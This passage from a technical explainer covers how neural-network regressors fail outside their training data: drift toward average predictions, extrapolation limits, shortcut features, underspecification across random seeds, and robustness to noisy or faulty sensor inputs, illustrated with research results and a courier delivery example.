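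Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets. Six are classification problems: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, furniture pictures in different styles, two sets in which the test images show new subtypes of familiar classes, and Amazon reviews from different groups of users. The other two are regression problems. In UTKFace, a network estimates a person's age from a photograph, and they blurred the test photographs by increasing amounts. In SkinLesionPixels, the inputs are close-up images of skin, and the test images came from patients in other countries.

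To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. They then compared the classifier's score with the distance between the network's predictions and the optimal constant. In both regression problems, the predictions were generally closer to the constant on less familiar test sets.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kang and colleagues enlarged the shift in the Amazon reviews by keeping only new reviews that had been classified wrongly, and classifiers tend to be less confident when they make mistakes. The two regression problems used the Gaussian loss. The tests with squared error used networks that predicted the reward for choosing each category, which is formally regression, but not a typical case. It is therefore reasonable to expect drift in an ordinary image regressor trained with squared error, but there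 is little direct evidence for it.

The proposed explanation has two parts. The first is that unfamiliar inputs weaken the signal passing through the network. Each layer multiplies the features φ from the previous layer by a weight matrix W, adds a bias b and applies an activation. Training tends to produce weight matrices that respond strongly to only a few directions, the ones in which the features of training inputs vary. The features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so Wφ is smaller. This reduction builds up from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases. The second part is that the biases alone happen to give a prediction close to the optimal constant.

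Suppose an age estimator outputs 33, about the average age in its training data, plus a contribution from the features. For a sharp photograph of an 80-year-old, the features add 45 and the estimate is 78. If blur reduces their contribution to a tenth of that, the estimate falls to 37.5.

Kang and colleagues confirmed both parts of this explanation in networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Rotating the digits or adding noise to the pictures made the features in the later layers smaller, and when they removed the features' contribution near the end of the network, the output was close to the optimal constant. They also proved that features can shrink in this way, but only for a simplified network that separates two classes, so the evidence for regressors is mainly experimental.

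Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. When they altered digit images to mislead a classifier, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. Adding isolated bright and dark pixels to UTKFace images also moved predictions away from the constant, towards higher ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the prediction depends less on whether an input is unfamiliar than on whether the change resembles something the network uses. "Noisy, missing and deliberately altered inputs" discusses such cases further.

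### Whether the two results conflict

Xu and colleagues move an input outward along a ray by multiplying all its values by the same growing number. Kang and colleagues instead change the content of an image while keeping its pixel values within their usual range. Blurring a face, for example, makes the image unfamiliar without pushing any pixel value outside that range.

The same network can show both patterns. Take a ReLU network whose only bias is a constant b added at the end, one of the simplified forms that Kang and colleagues analyse. Multiplying every input by a positive number k then multiplies everything before the bias by k, so

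f(kx) = b + k·s(x)

where s(x) is the contribution of the features. If the age estimator has this form, the blurred photograph has b = 33 and s = 4.5. At k = 1 the estimate is 37.5, close to the average, but at k = 100 it is 483. Normal photographs never have such large values, but a software fault could produce them. If a developer trains a network on pixels between 0 and 1 and later feeds it the raw values between 0 and 255, k is 255.

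Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference partly to normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside a network and keep them from growing. This probably matters for inputs with very large values. But Kang and colleagues found similar shrinkage in digit and CIFAR-10 networks without normalisation, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation. The fixed range of pixel values and the large number of inputs seem at least as important.

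Far from its training data, a tabular regressor with a few inputs and ReLU units will probably make predictions that follow a straight line. Suppose the courier's network predicts 60 minutes for a 40-kilometre trip, the longest in its records, and adds 1.5 minutes for each further kilometre. It would predict 60 + 260 × 1.5 = 450 minutes for the 300-kilometre trip, even if the trip is mostly on a motorway and takes 200 minutes. An image regressor's predictions are more likely to drift toward the average. If the firm estimates parcel weights from photographs and the camera lens fogs up, heavy and light parcels will probably all get estimates near the average weight.

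Rocha and colleagues consider drift towards a constant the more dangerous failure in some respects, because a plausible value attracts less suspicion than one that is obviously too large. This seems right for inputs far from the data, where a dispatcher would question a prediction of 450 minutes but an average parcel weight would look normal. Just outside the data, though, the error from a straight line can be equally hard to notice. At x = 1.2, the two-unit network gives 1.3 instead of 1.44. Drift also makes a batch of predictions vary less than usual, so the firm could notice that its predicted parcel weights had suddenly become very similar. "Forecasting record-breaking weather" examines whether a similar pull towards familiar values limits forecasts of extremes.

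Developers can sometimes make use of a network's drift toward average predictions on unfamiliar data. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible choice, with a reward of 1 for a correct category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, the average reward for choosing any one of them is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that predicts average rewards declines to answer. These networks declined more often as the inputs shifted further from the training data, while ordinary classifiers almost never did.

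### Why data alone cannot settle the answer

Whether a network extrapolates along a straight line or predicts a constant, its prediction is a guess about a region with no data. That guess can be wrong no matter how many examples developers collect within the region the training data covers.

1. Records from inside the support only provide information about the relation between inputs and outcomes there.
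2. For any relation that fits the records, there are others that match it throughout the support and differ from it outside by any amount. For example, x² and x² + 5·relu(x − 1) are identical between 0 and 1, but at x = 3 they are 9 and 19.
3. A method that uses only the records cannot distinguish between two such relations, because both would produce the same records.
4. Whatever the method predicts at x = 3, it will therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

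Anyone who rejects the second relation in the example as contrived, because it has a kink exactly where the data end, is assuming that the true relation has no kinks. The records between 0 and 1 don't show this. Correct extrapolation is possible, but it needs an assumption, which a developer may state openly or build into the network without noticing. Other evidence, such as a physical law that has held in thousands of experiments, can strongly support the assumption.

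*From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) describes ten networks that started from different random weights and were trained on the same noiseless data. For each of three sizes of training region, the networks agreed inside the region and tended to disagree outside it. Agreement outside the region would not have proved them right. For example, data from a quadratic has only one best-fitting straight line, but that line is still the wrong function.

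Two real candidates will rarely match exactly inside the support, so it is worth asking how close they must be before the data fail to separate them. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a bound. Let ε be the root mean square difference between two candidate relations over the training inputs, σ the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of examples. For any method of choosing between them, the chance of being right, in whichever case is worse for that method, is at most

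Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and n = 100, this is Φ(0.25), or about 60%, little better than a coin toss. With 10,000 examples it is Φ(2.5), about 99%, so the bound no longer rules out a reliable choice. If the candidates match exactly, ε is zero and the bound stays at 50% for any n. More data can therefore help to choose between relations that differ slightly inside the support, but only if the developers have thought of the right candidates.

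In one experiment, Aguilar and colleagues compared x² with 4^(x−1). Both functions equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they differ only moderately in between, but at x = 10 they equal 100 and 262,144. The researchers generated noisy training data from x² between x = 1 and x = 2, then tested the models between 2 and 10. They measured the average error as a percentage of the average true value. An ordinary network had an error of 1.2% inside the training range and 85.1% outside it. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of both x and y, which assumes a power law, had an error of 3.2% outside the range. A straight line fitted to x and the logarithm of y, which assumes an exponential, had an error of 3.2% inside the range and more than 9,999% outside it.

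### What an assumption buys

Some assumptions constrain a function outside the support more tightly than others. In *Engression* (2023), Shen and Meinshausen measure this by how much two functions that satisfy an assumption and match everywhere in the support can differ at a distance δ outside it. The table applies their results to a 50-kilometre trip when the longest recorded trip is 40 kilometres, so δ is 10 kilometres. The limit L on how fast the duration can change is 2 minutes per kilometre.

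| Assumption about the relation | Largest disagreement | For the 50-kilometre trip |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 minutes |
| Changes at a rate of at most L | 2Lδ | 40 minutes |
| Always increases | No limit | No limit |
| Always increases, at a rate of at most L | Lδ | 20 minutes |

Shen and Meinshausen's own method, engression, makes more use of the assumption that the relation always increases. Most regression models have the form Y = g(X) + η, where the noise η is added after the function g is applied. Engression instead assumes Y = g(X + η), where the noise is added to the input. For the courier, X might be the distance on the order form and X + η the distance actually driven, which can differ by up to 5 kilometres. Orders of 40 kilometres, the longest recorded distance, then include drives of 45, so the slowest of those deliveries give information about g beyond 40 kilometres.

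A network that only predicts the conditional mean would lose this information by averaging over it. Engression therefore trains a network to reproduce the whole distribution of outcomes at each input. The network receives random numbers along with x and produces simulated outcomes, and the loss compares these with the real ones. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, given unlimited data, the method recovers g exactly up to x_max + η_max, where x_max is the largest training input and η_max is the largest value the noise can take. The proof requires that g is smooth, always increasing (or always decreasing) and not linear, and that the noise is symmetric and is added to x before g is applied. Under these conditions, noise with a wider range lets the method extrapolate further.

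The gain is smaller for the conditional mean than for the conditional median, which the data fully determine up to 45 kilometres. The mean duration of a 42-kilometre order depends on drives of up to 47 kilometres, but the data determine g only up to 45. Under the same limit of 2 minutes per kilometre, and if all detours between −5 and 5 kilometres are equally likely, the largest disagreement at 42 kilometres is 0.4 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for ordinary regression.

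If the noise enters after g, the method loses its advantage but does not fail wildly. Shen and Meinshausen analyse a quadratic relation with training inputs at only two points, where engression tends towards the straight line through them. If the relation is x + x² and the inputs are 1 and 2, that line is 4x − 2, which gives 10 at x = 3 instead of 12. Shen and Meinshausen also tested engression on real air-quality data, predicting one pollutant from another after training on the lowest quarter of the input values. Outside that range, the predictions of ordinary networks scattered widely, especially those of networks with more layers. Engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance and then deviated moderately, roughly as expected from the theory.

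Later work extends the method to other kinds of data. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) deals with new combinations of inputs, like the expensive item with a small discount and a high tax rate in the previous section. It requires training data that cover the range of each input separately and a relation that always rises or always falls. *ANGLE* (2026) adapts engression to outcomes that are angles and restricts the model to analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. This restriction helps much less with real data than in theory, because two analytic functions can be nearly the same on the training range and very different beyond it. Aguilar and colleagues give the example of sin(x) and a polynomial of degree nine that stays within about 1% of it between −π and π but moves rapidly away from it outside that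 range.

### Building in the form of the answer

A stronger assumption is that the developers know the form of the relation. By Kepler's third law, the time a planet takes to orbit its star is proportional to a^1.5 · M^(−0.5), where a is the size of the orbit and M is the mass of the star. Taking logarithms makes this relation linear. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 known planets with orbits less than half the size of Earth's and tested them on 481 planets with larger orbits. Linear regression on the logarithms gave exponents of 1.493 and −0.493 and had an average error of 3.8% on the larger orbits, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary network given the untransformed inputs.

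Giving a network the right inputs was not enough. With the same logarithms as the linear regression, the error on the larger orbits was still 60.9%, because the network was free to bend where the true relation is straight. TabPFN, the pretrained tabular network from the previous section, had a similar problem in the x² experiment. Even with logarithms, its predictions stayed within the range of the training outcomes, and its error was 85.4%. (On the mathematical tables, version 2.5 must have gone beyond that range.)

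In some of these experiments, the assumption accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on sin(x) between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. With x as the input, the test error was 155.9%. When they supplied sin(x) and cos(x) instead, the error fell to 0.3%, but the network then only had to copy one of its inputs.

Xu and colleagues describe a less trivial way to divide the work between the architecture and the trained part of a network. To find the quickest route through a road network, an algorithm repeatedly adds the time for one more road and keeps the smallest total. Taking the minimum is nonlinear, but if developers build it into the architecture, the trained part only has to learn the addition, which ReLU networks can extrapolate because it is linear. In their experiments, networks built this way predicted well on graphs larger than any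 in training.

Rocha and colleagues turn such results into a general criterion, which they call exactness at inference. By this criterion, a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. The model must be able to represent the true relation exactly, and the training data must be sufficient to identify it. A ReLU network can meet both conditions for |x| if the data include the corner at zero. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the data cover only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

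The criterion explains well which relations a network can follow to any distance, but it is too strict as a test of usefulness. The GELU network approximated x² tolerably some way outside its training range, and engression is useful near the boundary even when the form of g is unknown. Rocha and colleagues note that a sigmoid network can stay close to a relation that levels off without having learned anything about it outside the training data. A limit on the error may be enough for a developer who only needs to predict trips a few kilometres longer than those in the records.

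Developers usually can't confirm from the training range that they have given a network the right structure. Aguilar and colleagues tested this with a repeating function of several inputs. Outside the training range, the network's RMSE was 0.008 with features of the correct frequency, 0.258 when the frequency was 10% too low, and 0.554 with no such features. Inside the training range, however, the network with the wrong frequency had an average error of 0.004, half that of the network with the correct one, so a developer who went by the ordinary test score would have chosen the wrong frequency. In a related test with four inputs that act together, supplying the correct features for only some of them gave a larger error than supplying none.

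## Models that fit the data for the wrong reasons

A regressor can also fail on inputs whose values are all individually ordinary if it has learned to predict from the wrong features. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not in deployment. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many networks that fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Some of those networks may rely on a shortcut and others not. Developers can't tell from the test score which kind they have, so they have to examine the network itself.

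### Two inputs that predict equally well

Suppose the courier firm charges £1 per kilometre, and its records contain both the distance d in kilometres and the fee f in pounds. A delivery takes 10 minutes plus 1.5 minutes per kilometre on average. Consider predictions of the form

g(d, f) = 10 + 1.5·[(1 − w)·d + w·f]

With w = 0 the prediction depends only on the distance, and with w = 1 only on the fee. In every record d equals f, so the bracket equals d whatever w is. All the mixtures therefore make identical predictions, and their errors match on the training records and on any held-out ones. If durations vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, each mixture has a mean squared error of 25.

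Then the firm halves its prices. The trips take as long as before, but f is now d/2, so each mixture underestimates the average trip time by 0.75·w·d minutes. A 20-kilometre trip takes 40 minutes on average, but the even mixture, with w = 0.5, predicts 32.5 minutes and the fee-only model predicts 25. Over many such trips, the mean squared error rises from 25 to about 81 for the even mixture and to 250 for the fee-only model, while the distance-only model stays at 25.

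A distance of 20 kilometres and a fee of £10 are both common in the old records, but they never occur together. The new trips therefore lie outside the support, although neither input would look unusual if checked separately.

The mixture the firm gets can depend on the model's random starting weights. Suppose the firm fits a linear model by gradient descent, with one weight for distance and one for fee. The two inputs are identical in every record, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. If both start at zero, they end at 0.75 each, which is the even mixture. If they start at 0.3 for distance and −0.3 for fee, they end at 1.05 and 0.45, so w is 0.3. The error after the price cut depends on w, so it also depends on the random start.

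### When the shortcut improves the test score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the argument about underspecification its present form in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They distinguish it from "structural failure", in which the most accurate model for the training distribution has to use the shortcut. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous, and they may have used information that is not in the photograph. A network that ignored the ink would have scored lower on the test, but there may be no ink in deployment, because the network is supposed to help make that judgement.

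The courier's fee could cause a structural failure too. Suppose the recorded distance is a rough estimate with a standard error of 2 kilometres, while the firm calculates the fee from the planned route, with a standard error of 1 kilometre. If the two errors are independent and trip lengths vary widely, the best mixture weights each input by the inverse of its error variance, which puts 80% of the weight on the fee. With no other noise, the RMSE is then about 1.3 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for distance alone. But after the price cut, the prediction for a 20-kilometre trip is 12 minutes too low. More records from before the cut would only bring w closer to 0.8. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that even with unlimited data, a model with the lowest possible expected loss can be nearly perfect on the training distribution and fail on another.

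Structural failures and underspecification need different responses. In a structural failure, every well-trained network has much the same fault, and removing it reduces accuracy on ordinary data. With underspecification, the faults differ between networks, so there may be a better network with the same test score. Training several networks with different random seeds helps distinguish the two problems, as "Testing regressors before deployment" explains.

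### Networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 large networks to classify ImageNet pictures, using the same data and settings and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. On the standard test the classifiers averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A classifier's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated pictures. If pixelation had simply made the task harder, all 50 would have lost about the same amount of accuracy.

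This and most of the other large cases in the paper, such as diagnosing eye disease from photographs of the retina, are classification. Four cases are regressions, and the simplest is a forecast of an epidemic. The standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 per day, or a doubling every three and a half days. In the standard model, the share of the population infected at the peak is

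1 − (1 + ln R) / R, where R = βD

This is 30% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated noiseless epidemics from this model, then used gradient descent to fit the model to the early part of each one. The starting value of D determined which pair they got. Some forecasts fitted the early data identically, but their peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues also predicted eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so developers group them into clusters and use one variant from each. The researchers built 1,000 linear models that differed in which variants they used. The models had similar errors on British test data, but their errors varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between errors on the two groups was only 0.135, so the British test was almost useless for choosing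 a model for people from other backgrounds.

The third case is a mathematical analysis of wide networks with a random first layer. Two such networks with different random weights have the same error on ordinary data, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to raise the error of one network, can triple that network's error while leaving the other's almost unchanged.

Only the remaining regression used full-size deep networks. The task was to score how similar two sentences are in meaning, and the researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, with different random seeds. All of them predicted human scores with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.90. For many professions, the stress test checked whether a network rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between a network's preference and the real share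 of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. This correlation was only weakly associated with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.21), so a network doesn't need the stereotype to do the task well.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) cites later stress tests that found similar problems in medical imaging, language inference and clinical prediction. Much of that work is again on classification. The ten networks in the previous section are a further example, this time with regressors. They agreed inside their training region and tended to disagree outside it. There is less direct evidence for deep regressors than for classifiers, but the mechanism does not depend on the target being a category.

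### Shortcuts with continuous targets

Most research on shortcuts also concerns classifiers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, set out to fill the gap for regression. They consider training examples with an input x, a continuous target y and an attribute a, such as the camera that took a picture. The attribute is spurious if its relation to the target changes between training and test:

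p_train(y | a) ≠ p_test(y | a)

Deep spurious regression is the problem of learning from training data in which some combinations of attribute and target may be rare or missing, and predicting well on a test set that covers all combinations evenly.

Methods for classifiers usually start from a finite list of groups, such as "cows on grass" and "cows on a beach", and give more weight to the rare ones. A continuous target has no such groups. Developers can divide it into bins, but if they treat the bins as unrelated, they lose the information that an age of 41 is close to 42. Some bins will also have no examples with certain attributes, and reweighting can't make up for missing examples.

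Xu, Li and colleagues illustrated the difference with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. When each colour appeared mostly with certain digits, a classifier tended either to succeed or to fail on an unfamiliar pairing of digit and colour. When each colour appeared mostly with digits rotated to certain angles, the error grew smoothly with distance from that colour's common angles.

In a larger version, they rotated a handwritten 2 by up to 180 degrees and used four colours, each common in a different quarter of the range. Every quarter had the same number of training images, so no angle was rare. The mean error was 7.5 degrees for combinations of colour and angle with plenty of examples and 13.5 degrees for those with none. In the worst of the sparse combinations it was 92 degrees. The failure may be partly structural, because a 2 looks much the same upside down and the colour may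 have helped in training by showing which of the two angles was more likely.

Their four main datasets come from real tasks:

- UTKFace: a person's age from a photograph, with race as the attribute (17,620 training images)
- SkyFinder: the air temperature from outdoor webcam pictures, with the camera as the attribute (64,945 images from 47 cameras)
- PovertyMap: an area's wealth from satellite images, with the country as the attribute (6,034 images from 20 countries)
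- CodeNet: the running time of a computer program from its code, with the programming language as the attribute (19,500 programs in 13 languages)

The remedy gives each training example a weight that is larger where similar examples are scarce. It first smooths the counts over neighbouring target values within each attribute. It then borrows counts from related attributes. If n(b, a′) is the number of examples in target bin b with attribute a′, and K(a, a′) measures how closely a and a′ are related, the borrowed count is

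ñ(b, a) = Σ K(a, a′) · n(b, a′), summed over all attributes a′

and the weight is proportional to 1/ñ^α, where α controls how strongly the method favours rare cases. Suppose one camera has 2 pictures from days near 35 °C and a related camera has 40, and the first camera's K is 0.7 for itself and 0.3 for the other. The borrowed count is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 13.4. With α = 0.5, the weight falls from 0.71 to 0.27, because the second camera already provides much of the information about hot days.

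The two versions of the method differ in how they calculate K. L-MDS treats attributes as related if their target values have similar distributions. F-MDS compares the network's average internal features for each attribute and updates the comparison during training.

The table gives the mean absolute error with ordinary training and then with L-MDS. The last three columns group the combinations of target bin and attribute by how many training examples they have.

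| Dataset | All test cases | More than 100 | Fewer than 20 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (years) | 7.39 → 7.30 | 4.34 → 4.66 | 7.19 → 6.79 | 9.83 → 9.79 |
| SkyFinder (°C) | 3.68 → 3.54 | 2.27 → 2.38 | 4.49 → 4.17 | 5.22 → 4.78 |
| PovertyMap (index) | 0.504 → 0.486 | 0.256 → 0.271 | 0.494 → 0.467 | 0.744 → 0.720 |
| CodeNet (ms) | 268.7 → 243.4 | 165.4 → 163.7 | 529.8 → 440.2 | – |

L-MDS reduced the overall error by 1% to 9%, and by more where examples were few. On the three image datasets, it slightly increased the error where examples were plentiful. Even with L-MDS, the error for combinations with no examples was at least twice the error for well-covered ones.

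Much of the gain is possible without the new method. Weighting each example by the inverse square root of a simple count gave an error of 3.53 °C on SkyFinder and 248.2 milliseconds on CodeNet, close to L-MDS on both. RnC, an earlier method that orders a network's features by target value, did better on SkyFinder with 3.49 °C. Of the two methods from classification, DANN, which trains a network to remove information about the attribute from its internal features, was worse than ordinary training on all four datasets. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, was slightly better on two of the three datasets where the researchers tried it. L-MDS, F-MDS, DANN and GroupDRO also need the attribute of every training example, but developers often won't know which feature is the shortcut.

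It is also hard to tell how much of the extra error in the real datasets comes from shortcuts. People over 90 are rare in every racial group, so a network could do badly on them without using race. The rotated digits are better evidence on this point because every range of angles was equally common.

The UTKFace results also show slight evidence of underspecification. Over five random seeds, the overall error had a standard deviation of 0.1 years. Among the combinations with no training examples, the worst had an average error of 74 years, with a standard deviation of 7 years. Its arithmetic and geometric mean errors are the same, so it probably contains only one photograph, and the spread shows only how much the networks can differ on a single unfamiliar case.

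### A parallel from chest X-rays

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that harmful shortcuts may not be rare even when ordinary and shifted accuracy are strongly correlated, as in "How much accuracy is lost on shifted data". Their evidence comes from classifiers. They trained 1,800 classifiers on four collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection from elsewhere. Accuracy on the original collections had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the whole fifth collection. But on 55,000 of the fifth collection's 71,433 images (77%), the correlation was −0.60, so classifiers that were more accurate on the original collections tended to be less accurate on these images.

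Both figures can be true because a classifier that is slightly worse on most patients can still be better overall if it is much better on the rest. Suppose 77% of the patients are in one group, where classifier A gets 70% right and B gets 72%. If A gets 95% right on the remaining patients and B gets 60%, A's overall accuracy is about 76%, against 69% for B.

MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at a first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second. This is a stronger claim than the correlation, which describes a tendency across many classifiers. The researchers searched for the images that would make the correlation as negative as possible, so a hospital couldn't have identified these patients beforehand. But they chose the images using some classifiers and measured the correlation on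 others, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation stayed positive on random selections of images and was near zero on the images that classifiers most often got wrong, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result either.

A shortcut is a plausible explanation, but Salaudeen and colleagues did not identify one that accounts for the whole group. Such groups also vary a lot in size. In a test where classifiers had to recognise objects in sketches, the largest group with a clearly negative correlation made up only 6% of the images.

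### Whether more varied data is a cure

More data of the same kind can reduce the errors caused by shortcuts and underspecification, but does not necessarily remove them. When Xu, Li and colleagues went from a tenth of the UTKFace training images to all of them, the error of ordinary training fell from 14.0 to 7.4 years. For combinations with no examples it fell from 18.6 to 9.8 years, though the larger set also left fewer combinations empty. The 9.8-year error was still more than twice the error for well-covered combinations. In the courier example, more trips at £1 per kilometre would give no information about w.

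Records from a second city with the same prices wouldn't help either. If the second city instead charges £2 per kilometre, the fee alone no longer predicts the duration. But a network that can tell the cities apart, perhaps from the address, can halve the fee in the second city and fit every record perfectly. The network then relies on the combination of fee and city, and can still fail in a third city with other prices.

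Random discounts would break the correlation. If the firm gives vouchers of various sizes to randomly chosen customers, the fee varies among trips of the same distance, and nothing else in the record explains the difference. Even a few vouchers can have a large effect on training. If all trips are 20 kilometres long and 1% are half price, the fee-only model's mean squared error rises by 0.01 × 15² = 2.25, while the distance-only model's stays the same. The vouchers have to vary in size. If every trip were either full price or half price, a linear model would learn to ignore the fee, but a flexible network could still respond to it at any other price.

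Large and varied datasets don't reliably have this property. The chest X-rays came from four collections, and the negative correlation still appeared. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 image classifiers that started from a network trained on 300 million pictures. These did much better on altered pictures than ordinary classifiers did, but on pictures with altered contrast, accuracy still varied among them about twenty times as much as on the standard test.

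A developer may also be unable to tell from the inputs that the data contain a shortcut. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) studies the prediction of strain energy, the energy stored in a deformed material. It uses one training set that favours examples in which a spurious feature rose with the energy, and another that favours examples in which the feature fell as the energy rose. Along the main direction in which the inputs vary, the first set had a mean of −1 and a representative sample had a mean of 65, but both had standard deviations above 210, so the biased set looked ordinary. A developer can see the reversal by comparing the two training sets, but adding more examples like those in the first would make it harder to see.

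Developers can't randomise which country a village is in the way the courier can randomise its fees. If a model's shortcut depends on the country, they need data from countries where the correlation differs, and even then the next country may not resemble any of them.

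## Noisy, missing and deliberately altered inputs

The courier firm's network can also fail on an ordinary delivery if something damages the record before the network receives it. A sensor may drift, a connection may drop, a clerk may enter miles instead of kilometres, or someone may change a reading on purpose. The damage doesn't change how long the trip takes, so the right answer is the same as for the undamaged input. The extra error depends on how far the damage moves the prediction.

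### How far a small change can move a prediction

For a small change δ in the inputs, the prediction changes by approximately

g(x + δ) − g(x) ≈ ∇g(x) · δ

where the gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast the prediction changes with each input at x. If the courier's network adds 1.5 minutes per kilometre, a recorded distance that is 2 kilometres too long adds 3 minutes. The gradient measures only local sensitivity. The two-unit network that approximates x², for example, has a slope of 0.5 just below x = 0.5 and 1.5 above it. A Lipschitz constant L gives a bound that holds for every input and every change:

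|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes L as the worst-case gain. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the smallest valid L is the largest size the gradient reaches anywhere. For the two-unit network, this is 1.5. With many inputs, the gradient's size must be defined to match ‖δ‖. If ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single input, the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its components.

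In a linear model with 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, moving one input up or down by 0.1 changes the prediction by 0.001. If every input moves by 0.1 in a random direction, most of these effects cancel, and the total is typically about √1000 × 0.001, or 0.03. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0, about 32 times as much. The Lipschitz bound is also 1.0, because L is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and 10 × 0.1 = 1.

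A developer who tests this model only with random noise will therefore greatly underestimate how far small changes can move its prediction. Even among a million random patterns, the largest effect would typically be about 0.16. The ratio between the effects of aligned and random changes grows with the number of inputs. For a linear model, it is at most the square root of that number, or about 1.7 with three inputs.

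Accidental faults can also change many inputs at once. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions a buoy on which a low battery affected every temperature sensor. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or -0.01. If every input rises by 0.1, the prediction rises by 1.0 when all the weights are positive and doesn't change when half are negative. A test that adds independent noise to each input would reveal neither result.

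### Sensor faults in forecasting models

Windmann and colleagues tested seven forecasting methods on hourly records of air pollution in Beijing, a wind turbine's output, an electricity transformer and traffic at 862 points in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each model used 96 hours of readings to predict the pollution or the turbine's power for the next six hours, or every transformer or traffic series for the next 96.

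The researchers applied one of eight simulated faults at a time to the test inputs and left the true outcomes unchanged. The severity varied evenly from zero to a maximum. Random noise reached 1 standard deviation of each sensor's training readings, a constant offset reached 0.75 and a single spike reached 7.5. A stuck sensor could repeat one value for the whole 96-hour window. Most faults affected no more than half of the sensors, but a gap affected all of them and could cover half the window.

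The table gives each model's mean squared error on undamaged inputs, then under the input fault that raised it most. A model that always predicted the training average would have an error of roughly 1. GRU is a recurrent network, ModernTCN a convolutional network, PatchTST a transformer and DLinear a linear model.

| Data | Lowest error on undamaged inputs | Lowest error under worst fault |
|---|---|---|
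| Beijing pollution | GRU: 0.281 → 0.352 | GRU: 0.281 → 0.352 |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN: 0.336 → 0.397 | GRU: 0.346 → 0.368 |
| Transformer | PatchTST: 0.431 → 0.566 | DLinear: 0.438 → 0.548 |
| Traffic | PatchTST: 0.453 → 0.759 | ModernTCN: 0.575 → 0.728 |

Under faults, the model that was most accurate on undamaged inputs had an error at most 0.031 higher than the best model's. On the traffic data, ModernTCN has a lower average error than PatchTST only if the fault is present more than about 80% of the time. When the researchers made mild faults more common, PatchTST had the lowest error with and without faults. Accuracy on undamaged inputs was a less reliable guide for models further down the ranking. Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on other data, had a slightly lower error than TSMixer on undamaged traffic data (0.602 against 0.631) but a much higher error under its worst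 fault (1.150 against 0.814).

The ratio of the two errors can exaggerate the damage, as it did for shifted data. For DLinear's six-hour forecasts of the transformer's oil temperature, the worst fault raised the error sixfold, from 0.018 to 0.112. For its 96-hour forecasts of all seven transformer readings, the error rose by only a quarter, from 0.438 to 0.548. The absolute increases were similar, at 0.094 and 0.110, although the two sets of forecasts average their errors over different targets.

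In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on six datasets and reached a harsher conclusion. Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, and the model with the second-lowest clean error performed worst under faults. Part of the difference probably comes from where they placed the faults. They used a score to find the stretch of input that matters most to the forecast and damaged it, so their results are closer to a worst case than to typical conditions.

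All the catastrophic failures in Zhao and colleagues' tests came from faults that represent a lasting change in the system, such as a drift that spreads from one sensor to the parts that depend on it. The tests still scored the models' predictions against the future of the unchanged system. A real change of this kind would alter the future too, so a model that correctly followed the new behaviour would score badly. Some of the fragility may therefore come from the scoring. Windmann and colleagues excluded such changes because the recorded outcomes would no longer be correct.

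### Gaps, default values and impossible combinations

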